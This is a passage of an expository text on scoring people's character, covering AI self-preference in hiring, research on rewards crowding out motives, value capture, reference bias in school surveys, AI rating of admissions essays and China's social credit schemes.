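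Employers also increasingly use AI to read applications, so an applicant's choice of writing tool can affect the result. Pagan and colleagues describe an experiment from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and colleagues, 2025). In it, language models chose résumés they had written over equivalent human-written ones 67 to 82 per cent of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist.

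Pagan and colleagues tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, they had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates, then had nine of those models score the letters. The nine models mostly gave high scores to letters from the same models, mainly because they rewarded the same features of style, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement. In the worst case, where strong candidates used a low-scoring model and weaker candidates used a high-scoring one, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the choice of model. Small models that applicants can run free on their own laptops scored worst, so this bias may disadvantage people who can't afford a subscription.

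The bias was much smaller when the scoring models also saw candidates' CVs. On a ten-point scale, the advantage of the most popular writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points. This suggests that a developer who scores character should rely more on what people have done than on how they write about it, provided the record of their actions is hard to fake.

None of these experiments scored honesty or generosity. But if a lender's model scored Ruth's honesty from her messages, the score might depend partly on which assistant had drafted them. If her own assistant scored them, it might score the messages it had drafted higher than those she wrote herself.

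## How scores and rewards change motives and ideals

A user who does extra kind acts to earn a label may stop when the label disappears and be much the same person as before. But a score could also change what she cares about, and that change might outlast the score. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with payments, prizes and fines, so applying it to scores requires a further inference.

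### How a reward could weaken a motive

Suppose a charity starts paying Ruth $5 for each visit to Mrs Alder and stops after a year. If she then visits less often than she did before the payments began, the money has probably crowded out some of her earlier motive. A drop during the year of payments would be harder to interpret. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can give less when rewarded simply because the reward makes their giving look less generous.

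Researchers have several explanations for a lasting loss of motivation. Ruth used to think she visited Mrs Alder because she liked her, but the money is such an obvious reason that she might come to think she goes for that, and so see no reason to go when it stops. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. The payment might also feel like control, as if the charity were making her go on visits she once chose freely.

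A third explanation is that money puts a price on a duty. If Ruth promises to come on Saturday but stays at home, she has let Mrs Alder down. If the charity fines her $5 for each missed visit, she may feel that she has bought the Saturday off.

These explanations have different implications for character scores. If the harm comes from people feeling controlled, a score that Ruth can switch off should do less harm than one her employer requires. If it comes from people treating a penalty as a price, the worst design would deduct a fixed number of points for each lie.

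### Fines for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

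The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, worked out from the researchers' weekly counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with the fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended.

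Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would do something drastic, such as excluding their child, if they came late too often. They learned from the small fine that they would face nothing worse, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Alternatively, parents may at first have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way when the price dropped to zero.

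Only the second explanation involves a change in motives. Under the first, the parents may have been selfish all along and learned something useful. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either, though another of their experiments fits the second better. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 IQ test questions. Those who were also offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra.

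The Haifa result is not a general law about fines. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Americans surveyed about an imaginary day-care fine said it would make them late less often, although people don't always do what they say they would.

A character score might work like the Haifa fine. If Ruth loses two points for each white lie, she may decide that losing the points makes up for the lie. But a lower honesty score is also a judgment that she has been less honest, whereas a parking fee carries no criticism. The score could therefore add to her guilt instead of replacing it, and no experiment on fines can settle which would happen.

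### Rewards for helpful toddlers

The Haifa researchers didn't measure the parents' motives. A change of motive is easier to see in toddlers, who have had little time to learn about contracts. Warneken and Tomasello tested 36 German toddlers in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). An experimenter at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried but failed to reach it, and the child could pick it up and hand it back. Each time a child helped, the experimenter gave a reward in one group, gave praise in the second, and did not respond in the third. The reward was a cube that jingled when the child dropped it into a machine.

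After a child had helped five times, the experimenter dropped more objects but no longer offered cubes or praise to anyone. Helping now also meant leaving an attractive musical toy.

| Earlier response to helping | Later trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| Cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped much less than the others. The difference between the children who were praised and those who got no response was small enough to be due to chance. Warneken and Tomasello doubt that such young children reason about their own motives, and suggest that helping became a means of getting something better. Some children may also have been waiting for the next cube.

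Each group had only 12 children, all of whom had already shown that they liked to help, because Warneken and Tomasello left out those who rarely or never did. They accept that rewards might do some good when a child has little inclination to help. A few other studies found similar effects. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) found that rewards also made children less willing to share at a cost to themselves. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication with four-year-olds, found that none of the children who received rewards stopped helping afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because just two of the twelve toddlers in the cube group had stopped completely, while the others mostly helped less often.

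Larger reviews give a better idea of when rewards do harm. In 1999 the psychologists Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments, many of them on enjoyable tasks such as puzzles. When people expected a tangible reward, the free time they later spent on the task fell by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what they had to do to earn the reward. Positive feedback increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations, though it helped children less than students. In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce reached a milder conclusion from much the same research. They found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks and did harm mostly on interesting tasks, when people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did.

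A generosity score has features of both categories. It is feedback, which tends to help, but Ruth would expect it every month, and it could feel controlling if someone else cared about the number.

### Rewards for giving blood

Blood donation was for decades the standard example of crowding out. The World Health Organization's guidelines opposed economic rewards for donors, partly for fear that payment would put off altruistic people and attract people with infected blood. In 2013 the economists Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies from Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Macis reports in an article about the review that 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donations. The rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and more valuable ones had larger effects. Where researchers could check the blood, they found no sign that it had become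 less safe.

The only reward that failed was a free cholesterol test, even though it had been among the most popular options when earlier researchers asked people what would persuade them to donate. Macis thinks much of the older evidence for crowding out is misleading because it relied on hypothetical questions like this. People who know a researcher is studying them may also care more about looking unselfish.

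The rewards also differed from a wage. Organisers usually gave them to people for turning up, whether or not they donated, and did not call them payment, so donors may have taken them as thanks. But thanks alone were not always enough. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues tested information, social and economic rewards in a large trial in Argentina (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*), and only the more valuable economic rewards brought in more blood.

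These trials are strong evidence that modest rewards can increase good conduct, but they measured donations, not motives. Suppose a gift card puts off 10 of 100 regular donors and attracts 30 new ones. Donations rise by 20, which is what a hospital cares about, even though some people have lost their earlier motive. Someone who wants to use donations to judge generosity would care about those 10 people and whether the 30 newcomers would come without a gift card.

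### Becoming generous by practice

In Aristotle's account of habituation, people can start acting well because of outside pressure. A child shares because her parents tell her to, and laws do something similar for adults. With good guidance, the learner gradually comes to see why the act is right and to enjoy it.

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tested part of this idea by checking whether cooperating when it earns people more carries over to choices where it doesn't. In their first experiment, 96 people played rounds of a game in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 4 units, and if both cheated, each earned 1. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 5 units in the first version and 6 in the second, and the partner got nothing. After each round, the same pair played again with a probability of 7/8 in the first version and 1/8 in the second.

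The chance of another round determines whether a player earns more by cooperating or by cheating. Suppose her partner will cooperate until she cheats and never again after that. If she cheats, she loses 3 units (4 minus 1) in every later round. If the probability of another round is δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which is 7 in the first version and 1/7 in the second. By cheating, she would gain 1 unit and later lose 21 in the first version, but gain 2 and later lose only about 0.4 in the second. As expected, most people learned to cooperate in the first version and to cheat in the second.

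Everyone then made several one-off, anonymous decisions. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 per cent of their money, compared with 9.5 per cent for the others. Peysakhovich and Rand got a similar result online with 237 Americans (27.4 against 16.5 per cent). The recipients there had taken no part in the first game, so the givers weren't repaying anyone. In a second laboratory experiment, people from the cooperative version were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness in others.

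Less than 20 minutes of self-interested cooperation can make people more generous than the same time in a setting where cheating pays. But everybody played one version or the other, so the difference may come from the second version making people more selfish. The researchers measured the effect immediately, and they cite other studies in which cooperation fell quickly once it stopped paying. A reputation system is more like a character score than a repeated game is, and the researchers also mention a 2004 experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which experience with such a system may have reduced people's trust afterwards.

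The carry-over was also clear only among people who got at least one answer wrong on a short test of whether they stop to think. This suggests that the players had acquired a reflex that reflection could override, which is less than Aristotle requires of someone learning virtue.

The results for the toddlers and the players seem to conflict, but unlike the players, the toddlers already wanted to help, so a reward could damage an existing motive. In a 1973 study that Macis discusses, an offer of money made people who had never given blood more likely to donate, but made previous donors less likely to. Macis is cautious about this result because the researcher mentioned the money when recruiting people for the study. If the pattern is real, a generosity score might make stingy users more generous and generous users less so, and an average over all users could hide both effects.

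### When a score replaces an ideal

None of these experiments gave anyone a character score. The parents faced a fine, the toddlers got cubes, the donors got gifts and the players earned money. Some toddlers received praise, which is the closest to a favourable score, and it did no clear harm. Research on scores and rankings is mostly observational, and much of it concerns what people value rather than how hard they try.

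In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbit step counters. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear number for steps but no comparable measure of art or friendship.

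Value capture has three parts in Nguyen's account. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. She meets an explicit and usually simpler version of those values in her surroundings, often a number. She then takes on that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life.

Suppose Ruth installs an app that awards one point for every $10 she donates and five for every hour she volunteers with a registered charity. At first, her idea of generosity also includes patience with difficult people and not keeping count of favours, though she couldn't write down a definition. She uses the points to push herself to do more. Every few months she asks herself whether this has helped anyone, and she would delete the app if it hadn't. Nguyen doesn't count this as value capture, because Ruth is still guided by her own idea of generosity.

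After a while she stops asking. One evening a friend whose marriage is ending wants to talk, but Ruth goes to her three-hour shift at the food bank, which is worth 15 points. She would still say that generosity means caring about other people, but she opens the app to find out whether she has had a generous month. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because she now applies the value according to her score while still describing it in the old way. In the complete form, her description changes too, and she would say that generosity is donating and volunteering.

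Nobody has paid Ruth or forced her to do anything, and the food bank is better off. The trouble is that she hasn't adapted this value to suit herself. Its coming from outside can't be the problem, since Nguyen accepts that people get most of their values from parents, friends and culture. Nguyen was miserable trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty in rock climbing, and enjoyed it only with a more personal goal, to climb elegantly. Ruth might similarly find that she is a good listener and a poor fundraiser, but the app gives her no reason to find out.

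Scores are hard to adapt in this way because institutions need them to mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen's example is the hide, an old English measure for the amount of land that would support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only local people could judge it. Distant officials can manage acres much more easily, though an acre may feed a family or nobody. Dollars donated are like acres in both respects. Nguyen thinks a common standard is sometimes worth this loss, for example when millions of people have to work towards a vaccination target, but sees less to gain from one for more personal values.

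The evidence for value capture comes mainly from institutions. Nguyen relies on a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder, who read online discussions among applicants. Before the rankings, choosing a school often made students think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Employers also look at the rankings, so some students were only being practical.

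Another of Nguyen's examples is harder to explain by money or jobs. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life, along with a long report on how much the index leaves out. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, though no reward depended on it. They may have wanted prestige, and governments are not people, but the case suggests that a score can attract effort even without payment.

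An AI assistant could partly avoid Nguyen's objection. It knows Ruth's circumstances, and it could ask what generosity means to her and revise its measure as she changes her mind. But her score could not then be compared with anyone else's, so a lender or a dating service would have little use for it. Commercial pressure would therefore favour a standardised score.

### Praise, honours and examining one's conscience

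People judged each other's characters long before apps, and they knew about some of these risks. Praise usually supports the motive a person already has, which may be why it did the toddlers no clear harm. But Warneken and Tomasello note that, on some theories, someone who acts only to be praised would lose her inner motive too. Aristotle similarly thought that soldiers who face danger for honour come close to true courage without quite having it, and he ranked them above soldiers who stand firm only because they fear their officers.

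Religious traditions have both warned against keeping count and encouraged it. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells people who give alms not to let the left hand know what the right is doing. Yet in the sixteenth century Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, taught people to pick one fault, mark a dot on a line each time they committed it, and compare the lines from day to day. Benjamin Franklin later kept a chart of thirteen virtues. He admitted that he had been more successful at appearing humble than at being humble.

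Ignatius's dots are a kind of character score, and they carry some of the same risks. A person could become anxious about the dots or proud of a clean line. But she chose the fault herself, she knew what had led to each dot, and the record was of no use to anyone else. An assistant's score covers far more of her life by a standard she didn't set, and other people can ask to see it. It may also seem more trustworthy than it is. Nguyen suggests that people trust numbers partly because they are easy to take in, so "82" may persuade Ruth more than a friend's hesitant opinion, even if the friend knows her better.

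An AI system that records people's faults also takes over the work of noticing them. Barrera (2022), in *Moral Cultivation and the Quantified Self*, argues that data profiles give a reduced picture of a life, and that studying one is different from cultivating a better character. This argument is philosophical, not experimental, and some people may well be more honest with themselves when they can see the data. But Ignatius also told people to put a hand to their chest whenever they slipped, so that they would learn to catch themselves. If Ruth's assistant sends her a list of her lies every Sunday, she may get a more complete record than Ignatius's method would give her, but less practice at noticing a lie as she tells it.

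## Measuring character in schools

Unlike Ruth, who asked for a score, schoolchildren rarely get to choose whether they are measured. Educators have looked for ways to measure children's character since Hartshorne and May's tests in the 1920s, partly because schools that try to teach character need to know whether they are succeeding. Educators in the United States gained a political reason in 2002, when the federal No Child Left Behind Act made officials judge schools largely by test scores. Many teachers feared that schools would neglect whatever had no score.

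### Tests of moral reasoning

In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing young people about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, whichever way they decided. Saying that Heinz might go to prison scored low, appealing to law and order scored in the middle, and weighing the right to life against the right to property scored high.

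In the 1970s Kohlberg's student James Rest turned this into a multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test. After each dilemma, people read 12 short statements of what might matter, rate them all and rank the four most important. The Online Ethics Center's *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)* describes three kinds of thinking that the statements represent: personal interest, maintaining norms, and "postconventional" thinking, which judges laws and customs by shared ideals. The classic score counts only postconventional statements, with four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth. Someone who ranks such statements first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma.

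Kohlberg teased users of the test that it reminded him of alchemy, because it seemed to get gold out of mere ratings. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) argues in reply that interviews have their own faults. People may recognise a good moral reason that they couldn't have put into words, just as it is easier to pick out your telephone number of ten years ago from a list than to recall it. Interview results also tend to resemble the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) concludes that the test captures the largely intuitive beginnings of moral understanding, while the interview captures the most that a person can explain.

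Neither method measures conduct. Someone can pick the best reason for returning an overpayment and still keep the money. Rest came to treat judgement as one of four things behind a moral act, along with noticing the moral issue, caring about it more than about other goals, and carrying the decision through. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) includes correlations with helpful behaviour among its criteria for the test's validity, so reasoning may help predict conduct in a large group, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular pupil will cheat.

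The Defining Issues Test also concerns a part of morality that has little to do with Ruth's question. Rest and colleagues say it works better for "macromorality", which is about laws and institutions, than for "micromorality", which includes courtesy, punctuality and helping the people one meets. They accept that people think mostly of micromorality when they judge someone's personal virtue. Critics have also argued that the test measures political opinion. In a 1983 study by Emler and colleagues, conservative and moderate students scored higher when they answered as they thought a radical would.

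The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues, at the University of Birmingham, uses dilemmas closer to a teenager's life than the Heinz dilemma. Pupils read stories that test a character's honesty, courage or self-discipline, then rate and rank what the character might do and why. They score points when their choices match those of a panel of experts. In 2015 the centre reported results for more than 10,000 British pupils, mostly aged 14 and 15, whose answers matched the experts' by a little over 40 per cent on average. Pupils can still do well by knowing what adults want to hear, and poor reading can lower their scores.

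### Reference bias

Schools more often use surveys in which pupils describe themselves, because they are quick and cheap. Most of the research covers self-control and grit (perseverance towards long-term goals), which are not moral traits as honesty is, since a swindler can have both. But the surveys have a fault that could affect self-ratings of any trait.

In *Promise and Paradox* (2016), West, Kraft and colleagues surveyed 1,368 eighth-grade pupils, aged about 14, at 32 public schools in Boston. Five were charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. These five had more applicants than places and a strict "no excuses" approach to discipline. Since fourth grade, their pupils had gained 0.67 standard deviations more in maths than pupils at ordinary district schools, but they rated their own self-control 0.23 standard deviations lower.

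Children who apply to such schools might differ from those who don't, so West and colleagues also compared 200 applicants who had won or lost the admission lotteries. They estimated that each year at one of these schools raised maths scores by 0.11 standard deviations and cut absences by 1.4 days, but lowered self-rated self-control by 0.21 standard deviations and grit by 0.12.

Perhaps strict schools really do weaken self-control, because teachers do the controlling. West and colleagues think it more likely that the pupils had raised their standards. A child at a demanding school may think that a hard worker finishes all her homework and reviews her notes, while a child elsewhere may think that a hard worker takes her books home. Error of this kind is called reference bias. The simplest way to picture it is

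self-rating = conduct − standard

Suppose pupils rate themselves by subtracting their school's standard from their conduct. In a school where the standard is 50, two pupils with conduct of 50 and 60 rate themselves 0 and 10. In a stricter school where the standard is 75, two pupils with conduct of 65 and 75 rate themselves −10 and 0. Within each school, the better-behaved pupil gives herself the higher rating because both pupils subtract the same standard. But the stricter school has a lower average rating (−5 against 5) even though its average conduct is better (70 against 55).

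The Boston results are consistent with this. Pupils who rated themselves higher on self-control and grit had made larger gains in maths, but schools with higher average ratings had not. Charter pupils also described their schools as more demanding, rating their teachers' expectations 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 among district pupils.

Lira, O'Brien and colleagues tested the explanation on 229,685 students in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (2022). In their first study, 206,589 students at 562 Mexican high schools rated their own grit in one of two successive years. Among students with the same grades at the same school, those surveyed in the year when the school's grades were higher rated themselves lower. In the second study, of 21,818 American students, self-rated conscientiousness was lower when schoolmates who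 shared a class with the student had higher grades, but it had no link to the grades of other schoolmates. The researchers also asked how long someone must work to have done "a lot of homework". Students with high-achieving classmates gave longer times, so their standards were higher.

The third study followed 1,278 students from 15 charter high schools for six years to see who graduated from college. Besides rating themselves, 802 of them did a computer task in which they could practise easy subtraction or switch to games and videos. The table gives odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that higher scores went with better odds of graduating.

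| Measure at the end of high school | Students at the same school | Schools compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated self-control | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Self-rated grit | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction task | 1.17 | 1.58 |

Anyone who chose a school by its students' self-ratings would have tended to choose a worse one. The comparison covered only fifteen schools, and students were not randomly assigned to them. But the task results showed no such reversal, which is hard to explain if the self-ratings were accurate.

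Reference bias can also hide the effect of good teaching. Lira and colleagues cite a study in which people who had taken a course in interviewing skills rated their original skills lower than they had before the course. If lessons in honesty taught pupils to notice their small lies, the pupils might call themselves less honest afterwards even if they were lying less. If people with scrupulous colleagues rate their own honesty lower for the same reason, a model trained on self-reports could treat signs of a scrupulous workplace as signs of dishonesty.

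No single replacement for surveys works well. Researchers can ask students to rate imaginary characters first and adjust for how harshly each student rates, but this takes time and doesn't always help. Behavioural tasks avoid the problem of students judging themselves by different standards, but they are noisy. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022) compared a task with student and teacher questionnaires in 3,997 French students. Education Next's *Non-Cognitive Measures Not Ready for Accountability* describes another study, in which students' self-rated grit had no correlation with how long they worked on a hard problem or whether they would wait for a reward.

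*Validation of survey effort measures of grit and self-control* proposes a cleverer proxy, the number of survey questions a student skips or answers carelessly, on the theory that a survey is a small piece of schoolwork. This could work as long as students don't know about it, but if the measure counted for anything, teachers would tell them to answer every question.

Teachers have seen hundreds of children, so their standards are broader than a pupil's. Lira and colleagues suggest that this may be why teachers' ratings are more reliable than those of parents or pupils, and better at predicting how pupils do later. But teachers see children mainly in class, where an adult is watching, and they have an interest in the result if the ratings count towards the school's reputation.

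### Research measures and school ratings

In 2015 Angela Duckworth, the psychologist who popularised grit, and David Yeager argued against including it in school ratings. In their review, summarised in AERA's *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students' "Non-Cognitive" Skills* (2015), they accept that a few survey questions can help to predict education, income and crime. But a measure good enough for research may be unfit for ranking schools, promoting teachers or diagnosing a child.

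Duckworth and Yeager argue that a measure can be good enough for one use and not for another. A researcher who wants to know whether self-control goes with better grades can tolerate a lot of error in each child's score, because random errors largely cancel in a big sample. Reference bias doesn't cancel when someone compares schools, because students in the same school may judge themselves by the same standard. A school that did the most to build character could raise that standard and so score worst. Duckworth also told KUER (2015) that once the results matter to adults, those adults might press students to misrepresent themselves, perhaps without meaning to. Duckworth and Yeager recommend using several methods together and choosing them to suit the purpose.

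Six Californian school districts with nearly a million students, all members of a consortium called CORE, decided to include measures of character in their school ratings. CORE had federal permission to replace the usual test-based ratings with its own. *CORE Lessons* (Toch and Miller, 2019) describes how it surveyed students from fourth grade up on self-management, social awareness, confidence in their own ability, and the belief that ability can grow. Students reported, for example, how often they had come to class prepared. The survey results were to make up 8 per cent of a school's rating. The psychologist Angela Duckworth told the New York Times in 2016 that this was "a bad idea". Noah Bookman, a CORE executive, answered that the alternative was to do nothing.

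Researchers at Harvard looked for reference bias in CORE's pilot data and found no sign that it was widespread. Widespread bias should make self-ratings correlate more strongly with test scores within schools than across the whole network, but the correlation was weaker within schools. This is evidence against assuming that the Boston pattern holds everywhere. But the check could miss some bias if richer schools have both more confident students and higher scores, because that would strengthen the correlation across schools and could hide a difference in standards.

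CORE never tested Duckworth's other worry, because nobody lost a job or faced any serious penalty over a low survey score. The federal permission ended in 2017, and California left the surveys out of its new state ratings. The districts kept using them as feedback, without reporting results for individual students. At one high school in Fresno, only a third of students believed they could master the hardest topics in their classes, and the principal arranged training for all 100 staff. Teachers told Toch and Miller that they saw the surveys as a way to help students, though they might have felt differently if their pay had depended on the answers.

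### AI ratings of college application essays

American colleges have judged applicants' character for a century, and at first some did so to limit the number of Jewish students. Columbia University began to require a personal essay when its reliance on test scores was bringing in more of them. Admissions officers read the essays for "good character" and didn't have to explain their decisions, which made it easier to reject qualified Jewish applicants. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* because colleges still judge personal qualities by methods they don't disclose. They wanted to know whether an AI could do it more openly and consistently.

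The researchers obtained 309,594 applications from 2008 and 2009, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or a job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed: prosocial purpose, leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit. Prosocial purpose, the nearest to generosity, meant helping others, wanting to help them or reflecting on why helping matters. The researchers then trained RoBERTa language models to predict these marks, with a separate model for each quality and each kind of rater, and ran them on the remaining 306,463 essays.

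| Correlation | Research assistants | Admissions officers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and human, prosocial purpose | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Model and human, average of all seven | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Two humans, average of all seven | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The models' ratings matched people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other, probably because a model trained on many raters learns what they have in common and not each one's quirks. Admissions officers agreed so little with each other that an applicant's apparent character depended a good deal on who read the essay.

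The scores differed little between demographic groups, by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations on average in the large sample, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. The main exception was prosocial purpose, on which women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men, and the human raters had seen a similar difference. The models were about equally accurate for different groups. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021), however, found that the content of essays in 60,000 applications to the University of California tracked family income more closely than SAT scores did. Lira and colleagues suggest that qualities such as perseverance may be more evenly spread than the topics that rich and poor students write about.

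About 78 per cent of the students graduated within six years. After adjusting for test scores, background and activities, the odds of graduating were 1.08 or 1.12 times as high for students whose prosocial score was one standard deviation higher, depending on which raters had trained the model. For a student with an average chance of graduating, that is the difference between 78 per cent and 79 or 80 per cent. The seven scores alone would rank a random graduate above a random non-graduate 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

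This careful study shows that an AI can find talk of helping others in an essay, but nobody checked whether the applicants had helped anyone, and graduating from college is weak evidence of generosity. One of the models gave an extremely high prosocial score to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter", which Lira and colleagues offer as a warning that algorithms miss exceptions. They also cite Campbell's law and expect applicants to shape their essays to suit the algorithm, perhaps with ChatGPT. Richer applicants, they add, will be better placed to do so. They recommend that AI assist human readers without replacing them, and point out that no algorithm can decide which qualities a college ought to value.

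The essays were written long before ChatGPT, so the models did not have to deal with machine-written ones. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* estimates that about 10 per cent of application essays at one medical school were written with AI help in the first year the tools were widely available. It advises schools against trying to catch individual applicants, because detection is unreliable and a contest between detection and evasion would erode trust. An honest applicant whom a detector wrongly flagged would be judged dishonest.

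Colleges have started to use such systems anyway. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each short essay. For applicants in the 2025–26 cycle, it replaced one of them with an AI model, and it brings in another person when the two scores are far apart. Caltech has had an AI interview some applicants on video about research projects they submitted, so that staff can judge whether the work is theirs. It is harder to use a chatbot to prepare for an interview than to write an essay, but the interview tests whether applicants understand their projects, which is only part of honesty.

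### Points for good behaviour

A behaviour app can score a child all day, unlike occasional surveys and essays. In ClassDojo, which launched in 2011 and became popular in primary schools, each child has a cartoon monster. The teacher taps it to add a point for, say, helping others or to take one away for talking out of turn. She can show the totals on the classroom screen, and parents can follow them on their phones.

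The points can make a lesson calmer, and a parent may be glad to hear about a kind act the same day. But they are a poor measure of character, partly because they depend on the teacher. If a teacher gives points freely, the whole class will appear generous. Official discipline records have the same defect. In Boston, charter pupils spent nearly twice as many days suspended as district pupils, though they missed fewer days of school. West and colleagues attributed the extra days of suspension to the charter schools' stricter policies.

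ClassDojo's points are also a reward that every child expects and can see. In *The datafication of discipline* (2019), Manolev, Sullivan and Slee argue that the app creates a culture of surveillance and performance, in which children learn to do whatever earns points. Their paper is a critical analysis, not an experiment. Their worry is reasonable, because the toddlers who were rewarded with jingling cubes helped less readily once the cubes ran out. But the app also includes praise, which did the toddlers no clear harm.

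### Whether character education needs measurement

The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, a leading figure at the Jubilee Centre, defends trying to measure virtue but admits that existing tests fall well short of capturing what Aristotle meant by it. Schools influence children's character whether or not they measure it. A school that spends two hours a week on honesty lessons should want to know whether they work, and good intentions aren't evidence that they do. According to the centre's guidance, schools can assess progress if they look at it as a whole and don't rely only on what pupils say about themselves.

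Opponents reply that the measure will shape the lessons. West, who led the Boston study, warns in Education Next's *Should Non-Cognitive Skills Be Included in School Accountability Systems?* that superficial measures might lead to superficial teaching. A school can get pupils to think of themselves as considerate more easily than it can make them considerate. Grading individual children makes the problem worse. Some schools in the KIPP charter network issue each pupil a Character Growth Card, and a pupil who knows her teacher will fill one in has a reason to be kind that is unrelated to the child she is kind to.

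The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because schools can evaluate a course without grading any child. They need only compare averages for pupils who took the course and pupils who didn't, and the answers can be anonymous, which removes most of the incentive for pupils to make themselves look good. Unfortunately, this method also relies on self-ratings where they are least reliable. A good course in honesty is meant to raise pupils' standards, so pupils may rate themselves lower even if they have become more honest.

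An evaluator could observe conduct instead of relying on surveys, as Hartshorne and May did with their answer sheets and marked pencils. If randomly chosen classes took the course and later cheated less than the other classes on a test that seemed private, that would be far better evidence than any survey. But the test would require the school to deceive the pupils it was trying to teach honesty.

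## Social credit systems and the law on social scoring

Some Chinese cities give adults points for good behaviour and take points away for bad, much as teachers do with ClassDojo. These schemes are part of China's social credit system. The system does not give every citizen a single national score, though people outside China often believe it does. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, describe a patchwork of national lists and local schemes with different rules. A study by the legal scholar Lin Jianxing, summarised in IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), describes the system as still fragmented in October 2026.

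The official plan of 2014 helps explain the misunderstanding. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in the plan to let trustworthy people go anywhere while "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step". China also had an ordinary economic problem, since its lenders, according to AsiaGlobal Online, badly needed reliable data on who repays. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, adds that the Communist Party saw a moral crisis in every part of society and hoped technology would help fix it, but that this vision often clashed with what officials managed to build.

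### Blacklists, commercial scores and city points

Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, distinguishes four kinds of social credit.

| Kind | Who runs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | Serious breaches of the law |
| Financial credit reports | The government | Borrowing and repayment |
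| Commercial scores | Technology companies | Predicted creditworthiness |
| City points | City governments | Everyday conduct, good and bad |

The blacklists have the most serious consequences. The Supreme People's Court began a list of debtors in 2013 with about 32,000 names, according to iiab.live's *Social Credit System*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. People who ignore a court judgment can't buy luxury travel or make other expensive purchases until they settle what they owe, according to ChoZan's *China’s Social Credit System in 2025*, a marketing consultancy's guide. The court list records only that someone has not obeyed a ruling, so it isn't a character score in the usual sense. But its official term for these people translates as "dishonest persons subject to enforcement", which treats an unpaid debt as a flaw of character.

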